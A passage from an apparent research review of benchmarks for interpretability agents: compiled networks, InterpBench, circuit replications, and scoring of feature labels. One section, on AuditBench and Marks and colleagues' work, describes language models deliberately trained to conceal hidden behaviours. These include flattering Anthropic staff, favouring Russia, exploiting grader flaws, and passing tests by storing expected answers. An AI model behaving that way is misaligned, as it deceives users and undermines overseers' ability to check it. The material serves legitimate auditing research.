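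The test's usefulness depends on which position the experimenter changes. If the 1 at position one were changed to a 0 instead, the outputs would become 0, 0, 0, 1/4 under the running-fraction hypothesis and 1/4 throughout under the rival. All four outputs change in both cases, so an agent that recorded only whether the output had changed could not tell which hypothesis was right.

Most language models can't use later tokens, which would rule out the rival hypothesis from the start. The networks that Lindner and colleagues present can use them, and only the second line of the program prevents this here.

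Compiled networks are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. The network for the fraction of "x" holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the MLP's output of 1 or 0, and one holds the answer. Each of the program's variables is stored separately, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a person can interpret such a network just by looking at its activity. They recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

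They also used training to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions. The fraction network still worked with six numbers per position. A compressed sorting network got nearly every answer right, but its intermediate activity no longer closely matched the original's, even though the training rewarded a match at every layer. It seems to have stored each token's destination as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate slot for each possible destination. Further training can therefore make a network more realistic but leave its makers less sure how it works.

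### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, deal with this problem by training on interventions. They start with a compiled network and a fresh, somewhat larger one, and assign each working part of the compiled network a counterpart in the fresh one. Training then penalizes the fresh network in three situations:

- It gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
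- The experimenter swaps the activity of a counterpart between two inputs, and the output differs from what the compiled network gives after the same swap.
- The experimenter swaps the activity of a part that has no counterpart, and the output changes at all.

The third penalty is new. Without it, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the answer, so the program did not fully describe how the network worked. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until both swap tests succeeded every time on held-out data.

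InterpBench has 86 networks made this way. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, while the weights of the trained version are distributed much like those of a network trained normally on the same task. Automatic methods for finding circuits also behaved more similarly on the trained and normal networks than on the compiled and normal ones. But the InterpBench networks are still tiny, and each runs a single algorithm.

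The match with the program also depends on how the experimenter intervenes. In the trained network for the fraction of "x", swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output in at most 9% of cases, but setting one head outside the circuit to zero changed it in about 42%. Training allows such a head to add the same amount to the answer for every input, and setting the head to zero removes that amount. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable, but they accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true". An agent that set the head to zero would have some grounds for saying that it mattered.

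The training often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried it on 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. Another took too long to compile, which left 8 usable programs. The algorithms available for this kind of test are therefore probably ones that a small transformer learns easily.

### An agent on 84 known circuits

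Researchers have mostly used these networks to test whether a method can locate a circuit. Mueller and colleagues, for example, trained one for the Mary-and-John task to score methods against the true set of connections. Khan and colleagues instead gave their agent, HYVE, the circuit's location and tested whether it could explain what each component does.

Khan and colleagues' study has two parts. The first uses the 84 networks from InterpBench, which have built-in answers because a program determined what each component carries. The second uses the circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Nobody designed that circuit, so they worked out its reference answers by hand.

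The 84 circuits contain 163 components, 120 of them MLPs and 43 attention heads. The circuits have about two components on average and ten at most. The tasks include counting, sorting and matching tokens. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task because the agent might have remembered the published analysis.

For each network, the agent receives example inputs and outputs and a list of the components in the circuit, but no description of the task. It writes and runs Python code, with one library for observing activity and another for interventions. If the code fails, the agent can try again up to five times at each stage.

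Khan and colleagues score four things. The agent must sort each component into one of five categories:

- An *indicator* detects a property of one token.
- A *mapper* transforms the value at each position separately.
- A *combiner* merges two or more signals.
- An *aggregator* summarizes several positions.
- A *router* copies content from one position to another.

The agent also describes each component in a sentence. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each mark the sentence as wrong, partly right or right (0, 0.5 or 1), and the lower mark counts. They judge the agent's description of the whole task as either right or wrong. On a sample of the descriptions, the lower of the two models' marks agreed well with the lower of two human raters' marks. The fourth measure is the share of the agent's code that ran without an error.

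The researchers ran HYVE on four language models. They also ran a version with no interventions, which gave its first hypothesis as the final answer.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of component | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Description of component | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Description of task | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
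| Code that ran | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Description of component, no interventions | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Description of task, no interventions | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The category scores look better than they are. In this benchmark, 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators and the rest are routers, and 72 of the 120 MLPs are mappers. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, without running any code, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is only 3 points above this baseline, and the best score is 15 points above it.

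The task descriptions are also weak evidence that the agent understood the mechanism, because it can often work out the task from the examples. The prompt instructs it to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the network. On a subset of 31 networks, Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, although it intervened in fewer than half of them. Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE without its observation stage, which lowered the Claude version's score from 0.75 to 0.57. The agent could still intervene in that test, so neither of their reduced versions shows how well a language model would do from the examples alone.

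The descriptions of individual components are the best measure of the three. A score of 0.59 is a little higher than an agent would get for being partly right every time. Interventions raised the scores of the Claude and Gemini versions by 0.06 or 0.07 and barely changed those of the other two. Khan and colleagues still require a causal test before they accept a description, even if the first guess was correct.

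Running the whole benchmark cost about $34 with Gemini (roughly 21 cents per component) and $148 with Claude (roughly 91 cents per component). Claude's cost per component is close to what MAIA cost per neuron when researchers reran it with GPT-4o.

### Where the explanations went wrong

In the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the agent correctly hypothesized that the MLP detects "x". When the agent swapped the MLP's output between "x" and other tokens, each swap produced almost all of the change the hypothesis predicted.

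The agent's explanation of the attention head in the same network was only partly right. It correctly described the head as computing the running fraction from the MLP's signal, but added that the head attends more to positions with an "x". In the reference answer, the head attends equally to all positions so far. The agent's version can't be right if the head is averaging 1s and 0s. On "x a c x", a head that gave each "x" twice the weight of the other tokens would output 4/6 at the last position, but the correct fraction is 1/2.

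The planned experiment could not have revealed the mistake. The agent intended to replace the head's output with its average value, on inputs with different fractions of "x", and check whether the answers became less accurate. They would become less accurate whichever description of the head was correct. Looking at how the head divided its attention between the four tokens would have been more informative.

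Some explanations were wrong altogether. In a network that extracts the unique tokens from a sequence, one head counts how many times each token has appeared so far. The agent described this head as mainly preserving information at positions containing "c".

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components in more detail to see which step tended to fail. The three stronger models each formed hypotheses that were fully supported by their observations for 16 of the 17 components. Qwen did so for only 7, and often added details that it had no evidence for.

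Testing the hypotheses was harder. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 on a scale from 0 to 2 for whether a planned experiment really tested the hypothesis, followed by Gemini at 1.41, Claude at 1.24 and Qwen at 0.71. The human raters agreed much less on these scores than on the descriptions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4 made the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, or positions off by one because the agent had not counted the marker at the start of each sequence.

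Better tools would probably fix many of the coding errors, but choosing an experiment that can rule out the closest competing hypothesis is a research skill. Agents lacked the same skill when they missed an exception in FIND or the second of two attributes in the tests of SAIA.

### What short programs leave out

These results show that an agent can often work out what a component does when there is no published explanation for it to recall. As with FIND, they provide much less evidence about whether it could recognize an unfamiliar algorithm, because each component carries out an instruction that already has a name in RASP.

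Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of the programs and took the other 59 from TracrBench, a collection whose subtitle is "Generating interpretability testbeds with large language models". If one language model wrote an algorithm on request, another could probably propose it as a hypothesis, so these programs don't test whether an agent can reach human ideas that a language model might struggle with.

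The known answer also covers only whole components. Training sets what each head and MLP contributes, but not how the neurons inside an MLP produce that contribution. If an agent made a correct discovery about those neurons, it could not be checked against the known answer.

A harder test could use pairs of networks that give the same outputs through different mechanisms. For example, one network could find the fraction of "x" tokens so far by averaging 1s and 0s, as the compiled program does, while the other could count the "x" tokens and have a later MLP divide by the position. Both would produce the same input-output examples, so the agent would have to examine their internals to tell them apart. Adding mechanisms that no programmer would choose would begin to test whether the agent can go beyond familiar algorithms.

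### A circuit without a built-in answer

For the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues started from a 2025 analysis by Mamidanna and colleagues, which identified the important parts of the network but did not give each component a role. Khan and colleagues assigned roles to ten components through their own interventions on 99 sums that the model answered correctly. The scores therefore measure whether the agent agrees with the researchers who built it.

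Five of the ten are attention heads that carry one of the three numbers to the final position, and one is an MLP that helps with the calculation. The researchers deliberately included the other four, whose activity seems to point to the answer even though the network doesn't need them.

| Agent's language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
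| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description scores on the 84 small networks but by far the worst on this ten-component circuit. It tended to treat logit-lens readings as evidence of a causal effect, which may have caused few errors in the small networks because nearly every listed component there contributes. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models in general, but the result shows that a good score on networks with built-in answers may not carry over to a network that nobody designed.

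Claude used tests to correct its initial hypothesis about one attention head (layer 16, head 1). The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was a main route for that number. Removing the head did no damage, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing, and removing all three together supported this. In the researchers' own measurements, removing this head after suppressing the other two cut the model's accuracy from 41% to 12%.

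The first observation fit either role, so the agent needed the failed experiment to find the right one. The researchers had already identified the head as a backup, so this was a rediscovery.

### Language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can't train larger networks to follow a program part by part because the networks are too complicated. Some instead train a language model to have a hidden tendency and test whether an investigator can discover it.

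The first investigators were teams of people. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this, and three of the four teams found the hidden objective. A team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with autonomous agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), so that the test could be repeated on the same model.

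Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because one model is too few to compare tools on. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another writes code that passes tests by storing the expected answers.

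Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and concealed it in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models' answers then often revealed the behaviour when someone asked about it, so the researchers trained the models not to reveal it. This training used conversations that don't reveal the behaviour and, for some models, also penalised conversations that do.

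The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges that at least one describes the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran all of them, and returned the results, without examining the model's internals. In the most successful version, the model being audited continued plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs. When the agent had to write such texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs.

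Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that work on the model's internal activity: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an "activation oracle", which is a language model trained to describe activity in words. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the equivalent models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger form of concealment, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

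The activation oracle and one kind of steering were the most useful tools, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens helped little overall. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent spent its time on them.

The SAE did help in some cases. One of these models expresses scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. These features prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that generate prompts.

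The agent used these features as clues about what to ask. It did not have to identify the components that produce the scepticism, and doing so correctly would not have changed its score. Four differently trained models share each behaviour, and the same answer is right for all four even if their mechanisms differ. Unlike the 84 small networks, which test whether an agent can explain how a model works, AuditBench therefore tests whether internal tools help an agent discover what a model does.

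AuditBench has one advantage for studying how agents form hypotheses, because an auditor has to think of the behaviour from an almost unlimited range. In Khan and colleagues' study, the agent has examples of the task and a component with one narrow role, so it has few plausible hypotheses to consider. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was hard and checking one was comparatively easy, which is nearly the reverse of the small networks.

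For the model that stores expected test answers, the SAE features included ones for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for stored answers. Clues could also narrow the search. Some agents could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios focus on dangerous actions such as sabotage. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which is not among the 14 planted behaviours and which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

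## Attempts to reproduce published human analyses of circuits

The networks in the previous tests had known right answers because people had built them in. For a language model trained in the ordinary way, the nearest substitute is a published explanation that researchers worked out by hand. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent against six of these explanations. It seemed to do well, but they spend much of their paper explaining why that result is hard to interpret.

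### The indirect-object circuit

The best known of the six explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the network gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They identified 26 attention heads that together, roughly, list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and answer with the one that remains.

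*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the circuit backwards from the model's output. It first identified the attention heads that most directly affect the choice between the two names, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. Each step used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

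| Group | Heads | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal where it was |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
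| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend as the name movers do, but make the name less likely |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers stop working |

The evidence for the name movers is strong. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the correct name. Wang and colleagues also fed names through the weights that determine what each head passes on. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as expected if the explanation is right.

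Other parts of the analysis are less certain. Wang and colleagues left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They studied only attention heads, although the network couldn't do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. They were also surprised to find backup heads. Disabling all three name movers reduced the network's preference for the right name by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

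The circuit also failed its hardest test. If the 26 heads were the complete mechanism, removing some of them should do the same damage to the circuit as to the full network. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that broke this rule and found some for which the results differed by up to 3.09, compared with the network's normal preference of 3.56 for the right name. They couldn't interpret most of these sets.

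The paper itself describes its explanation as partial. An agent that worked out what the MLPs contribute would get no credit for that in a replication test.

### Six tasks and a judge

Haklay and colleagues chose six circuits for which people had already sorted the components into groups and described what each group does.

| Task | What the network has to do | Network | Components | Published groups |
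|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete the sentence about Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Give a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add "O" to "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Name the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
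| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first row has 18 heads rather than 26 because the researchers left out the eight backup heads. The 64 in the last row includes one head three times and another twice because each belongs to more than one published group.

The agent explained the supplied components one at a time, using the cycle of hypotheses and experiments described earlier. This took 6,382 tool calls in all. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the agent runs on, then sorted the components into groups based on the agent's descriptions, without running more experiments. The researchers ran the component analysis three times and the sorting five times for each analysis, giving 15 groupings per task.

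A second language model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads one of the agent's explanations and picks the published description that fits it best. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the right published group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same for the agent's groups. The judge matches each group's description to a published one, and the score is the share of the group's members that belong there, averaged over groups.
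- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and doesn't involve the judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published groups in whatever way makes the most components agree, and reports the share that do.

Suppose the agent puts the three name movers and one negative name mover in a single group, and the judge matches its description to the published name movers. Three of the four members are published name movers, so the group scores 75% on the second measure. If the agent had instead described the group as detecting repeated names, the group would score zero on the second measure, and its score on the third would stay the same.

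High scores on all three measures are easier to get than they sound. The judge answers a multiple-choice question, which has only two options in the greater-than task. In that task, one published group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so an agent that sorted components by type would match the published grouping perfectly. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries belong to one group, so an agent that gave every head that group's role would be right about 63% of the time.

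In one run, an agent studied layer 9, head 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. In the first readings, the head put more than 0.8 of its attention on the person who was not the giver. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including a rule about giving verbs, a rule about the other person in a pair, and a preference for names early in the sentence. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that after "to" the head attends to the person who isn't acting and makes that name more likely. This is close to the published role, though not an exact match.

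The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of the name, because patching had not transferred particular names. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that the head copies names, and with the agent's own logit-lens readings, which showed the head's output pointing almost entirely at one name. A judge choosing among six descriptions would probably still pick the name movers. The agent added that the head doesn't respond to companies or celestial bodies. This may well be true, but the published description contains nothing to compare it with.

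### The agent against a one-shot baseline

Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of results and had it explain each component in a single pass. The set contained output from all the tools on ten of the 20 example texts, including patching experiments with ten comparison texts drawn at random from the task.

Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system.

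This is compatible with the modest benefit Khan and colleagues found from interventions on their small networks. The reduced version of their agent had no causal evidence, whereas Haklay's one-shot system had plenty but could not choose which evidence to gather.

Haklay and colleagues think their scores miss the agent's main advantage, because comparing only final answers leaves out the research behind them. The agent wrote new sentences to find out how widely a hypothesis held. For example, it tested whether a head depended on human names by trying "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system could not run such follow-up tests.

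This is a reasonable criticism of the scores, but it doesn't show that the agent's experiments improved its explanations. If they did, its explanations should predict the heads' behaviour on new kinds of sentence better than the one-shot explanations do, and none of the three scores measures that. A simpler explanation for the tie is that people found many of these roles using attention patterns and patching on standard examples, so standard results of the same kind may be enough to find them again.

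### Doubtful published labels

When an agent disagrees with a published explanation, the explanation may be wrong. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) labelled layer 2, head 6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay's agent didn't consistently see this pattern. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

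That figure doesn't make the label clearly wrong, since the head could behave more regularly on the indirect-object sentences than on general text, and 42% is a lot for one position among many. But it's a weak basis for an answer key. Tigges and colleagues also used lenient criteria to follow heads through training. A head had to score above 10% on a test for its role, and removing it had to hurt performance. A head that met both conditions could still do something else most of the time.

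The entity-tracking labels look worse. In this task, the network reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must name the object in one of the boxes. The published analysis labels 40 heads *value fetchers*, meaning that they attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Both of Haklay's systems described several of these heads differently, so the researchers ran three tests on all 40, using 500 examples.

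Only 12 of the 40 heads gave the right object the most attention in more than half of the examples. The best head did so in 90% and the worst, layer 14, head 13, in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens's top prediction was a wrong object from the list more than half the time. For some heads, replacing the head's activity with activity from another example made the right answer more likely in 15% to 18% of cases, when it should have made it less likely.

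The label may still describe what the 40 heads do together, but the replication test applies it to each head individually, and there it is often wrong. Haklay and colleagues count cases like these as ones where their systems were more accurate than the published work. The systems flagged the old label as doubtful, and the checks support that but don't show that the systems' own descriptions of these heads are right.

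The roles that papers assign to attention heads also change as researchers learn more. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the probability of the correct name, and speculated that they protect the network from overconfident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) then described one GPT-2 small head's main role across all kinds of text, not just one task. Heads of this type attend to earlier words and make them less likely if the network already predicts them strongly. In GPT-2 small this lowers the probability of the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia it mostly lowers the probability of the wrong name, which helps the model predict the correct one. In 2022, a judge might have marked an agent wrong for describing the GPT-2 head as suppressing copies, because the literature had not yet described that role.

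### Recall and informed guessing

Claude may also have seen the published findings in its training data. Haklay and colleagues gave it the name of the indirect-object circuit and one example sentence, and asked what it knew without letting it search the web or run experiments. Claude named the paper and listed the heads by layer and number. It put 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, and its only errors in those groups were two extra heads that it listed as duplicate-token heads.

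GPT-5, the judge, described the circuit less accurately. It correctly named two of the three name-mover heads but listed two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads. It also attributed Wang and colleagues' work to Anthropic rather than to Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, though the one-shot system did describe layer 9, head 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems made mistakes on the circuit even though Claude could recite it almost perfectly, so imperfect scores don't show that a model hasn't seen the answers.

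The second indirect-object task, which uses Pythia, does little to rule out answers based on memory of published work. Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in Pythia models of several sizes as in GPT-2, with some differences, such as the lack of duplicate-token heads in the 160M model. Someone who remembered the GPT-2 circuit could therefore make a good first guess about the Pythia circuit without remembering anything about Pythia.

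Guessing is a separate problem and is harder to rule out. Claude was asked repeatedly about the entity-tracking circuit and said each time that it didn't know of one, but it often went on to describe how such a circuit would have to work. In one answer, early heads tie each object to its box, middle heads store the pairing, later heads work out which box the question is about, and the last heads fetch the object. In the published account, some heads read the structure of the list, some detect the position of the right object, some pass that position on, and some fetch the object. Claude's version lacks the most specific part, that the middle of the circuit passes on a position, but the outline is similar enough to help with a multiple-choice question.

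Such guesses are easier because few behaviours have been studied well, and because the task itself limits the plausible explanations. Finding an object in a list of boxes requires locating the box and then reading off its contents, so a description of those two steps will sound right for almost any network that succeeds.

Testing an agent on a newly published circuit prevents it from recalling the analysis, but it may still guess parts of the answer. For their study of Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues chose an addition circuit whose analysis appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary models they tested. The agent could still have guessed that some attention heads carry the three numbers to the place where the network adds them.

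A better safeguard would be a network that solves a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a candidate, a one-layer network with only two attention heads, trained from scratch on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. It solves the task perfectly by adding the two heads' outputs, without the chain of steps that GPT-2 small uses. An agent that recited the GPT-2 small circuit would be wrong about this network, and could not tell from the task that the circuit was different.

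### Mixing noise into the results

Haklay and colleagues tried to find out how much the agent relied on its experiments by corrupting the results. For each result they made a shuffled copy, with the same numbers attached to the wrong tokens, and gave the agent a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the true result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. If Claude were recalling the circuit from memory, its scores should hardly change as α rises. The example below shows how the mixture would change an invented set of attention weights.

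| Token | True weight | Shuffled weight | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| store | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| gave | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The researchers ran both systems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small at seven values of α, three times each. Scores barely changed for α up to 0.7 and fell substantially above that. Haklay and colleagues correctly conclude that memory alone can't explain the results. A system that ignored its experiments would have scored the same at every α.

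The flat stretch is harder to explain. Perhaps Claude could still see the true pattern. In the table, "gave" has twice the weight of "Mary" at α = 0.7, but if each sentence is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different word each time while the correct name keeps its extra weight. Anyone comparing ten sentences could notice that. Logit-lens readings might be even easier to interpret, because a shuffle across the whole vocabulary would usually put the false peak on a word unrelated to the sentence.

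The other possibility is that Claude remembered the circuit and needed the results only to confirm it. It could have kept the remembered answer while the results roughly agreed and dropped it when they became nonsense. The prompt's instruction to base conclusions only on experimental results would encourage it to do so. This behavior would produce the same curve, flat at first and then falling.

Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude can't recite would help to separate these explanations. If scores there also held up to about 0.7, the ability to tolerate noise would be enough to explain the flat stretch. If they fell sooner, memory probably helped in the original test. Another test could keep the results clean but change the label, giving the agent real results from an S-inhibition head under the number of a name mover. The agent would describe an S-inhibition head if it relied on its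 experiments, or a name mover if it relied on memory.

### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a published explanation. It is based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the network's output.

An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it passes on from them. For each pair of heads the researchers swap one set, run the network on 40 examples, and compare its probabilities for the next word before and after. They then do the same with the other set. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two effects:

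dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. In GPT-2 small, layer 10, head 0 is a name mover, and the other name movers were closer to it than heads from other groups were.

The researchers can use these distances to score any grouping of the heads. The *silhouette score* compares a head's average distance to the other members of its own group with its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. It is close to 1 if the head is much nearer to its own group, around 0 if it lies between the two, and negative if it is nearer to the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

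The table gives these scores for the published groupings, random groupings, and the two systems' groupings. The last column shows how similarly the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups rank the systems' groupings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
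| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The greater-than task is missing, and the measure would be of little use for it because all eight of the task's heads belong to one published group.

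The published human groupings beat random ones on every task, which is some evidence that both the groupings and the measure reflect real structure. The two systems' groupings also beat random ones but mostly scored below the published ones. Again, the agent did not consistently outperform the one-shot system. It scored higher on average on both indirect-object tasks and slightly lower on the other three.

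Some of the systems' groupings scored higher than the published ones, including one from each system for the acronym circuit. A few such scores are to be expected, because each system had 15 attempts and the scores varied widely. The acronym circuit also has only eight heads, which leaves few ways to group them.

On Pythia-160M, the silhouette score had no significant relation to agreement with the published groups (*p* = 0.81). The problem may be the published labels, since this is the circuit with the doubtful previous-token head, and four of its seven groups contain only one head, which leaves no within-group distance to measure. The silhouette score may instead work badly on this network, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

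The measure has its own weaknesses. Two heads that hardly affect the output will appear close together even if their functions differ, because swapping them changes almost nothing. Two heads that do the same job in different layers may appear far apart, because each was trained on the activations that reach its own layer. The measure also doesn't solve the problem of memorization, since an agent that recited the published grouping for GPT-2 small would get the published score of 0.21.

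Haklay and colleagues present this scoring method as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the best of several runs. Unlike a replication test, it can give a high score to a grouping that nobody has published. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent could put the three name movers together and wrongly describe them as counting commas without lowering its score.

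## Explanations of features scored by how well they predict activity

Haklay and colleagues' weight-swapping measure does not depend on what the agent wrote, but for SAE features, researchers most want to check the written label. An SAE can have a million features, and people have analysed almost none by hand. Researchers usually give the label to a second language model and test whether that model can predict when the feature is active. In its 2023 project, OpenAI had the model make a prediction for every token in a text, which researchers now call simulation scoring.

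### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that take less compute, along with Delphi, an open-source pipeline for labelling features. Delphi runs a large body of text through the target network and records where each feature is active. It then gives a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and the model writes a one-shot explanation.

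In *detection*, a second model, the scorer, reads the explanation and a mixture of excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. A typical version in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating excerpts and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long, so guessing would be right half the time.

In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" in texts about rivers, and the explanation is "the word 'bank'". That explanation would do well on fuzzing, because the scorer only has to notice whether "bank" is marked. It would do worse on detection if some of the excerpts were texts about money that also used the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

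Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Detection and fuzzing also agree with human judgment about as well as simulation does. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the texts, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

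A third test, *embedding* scoring, uses even less compute. A small model turns the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and the explanation scores well if its numbers are closer to those of the activating excerpts than to those of the other excerpts. These scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

### How a cruder explanation can score higher

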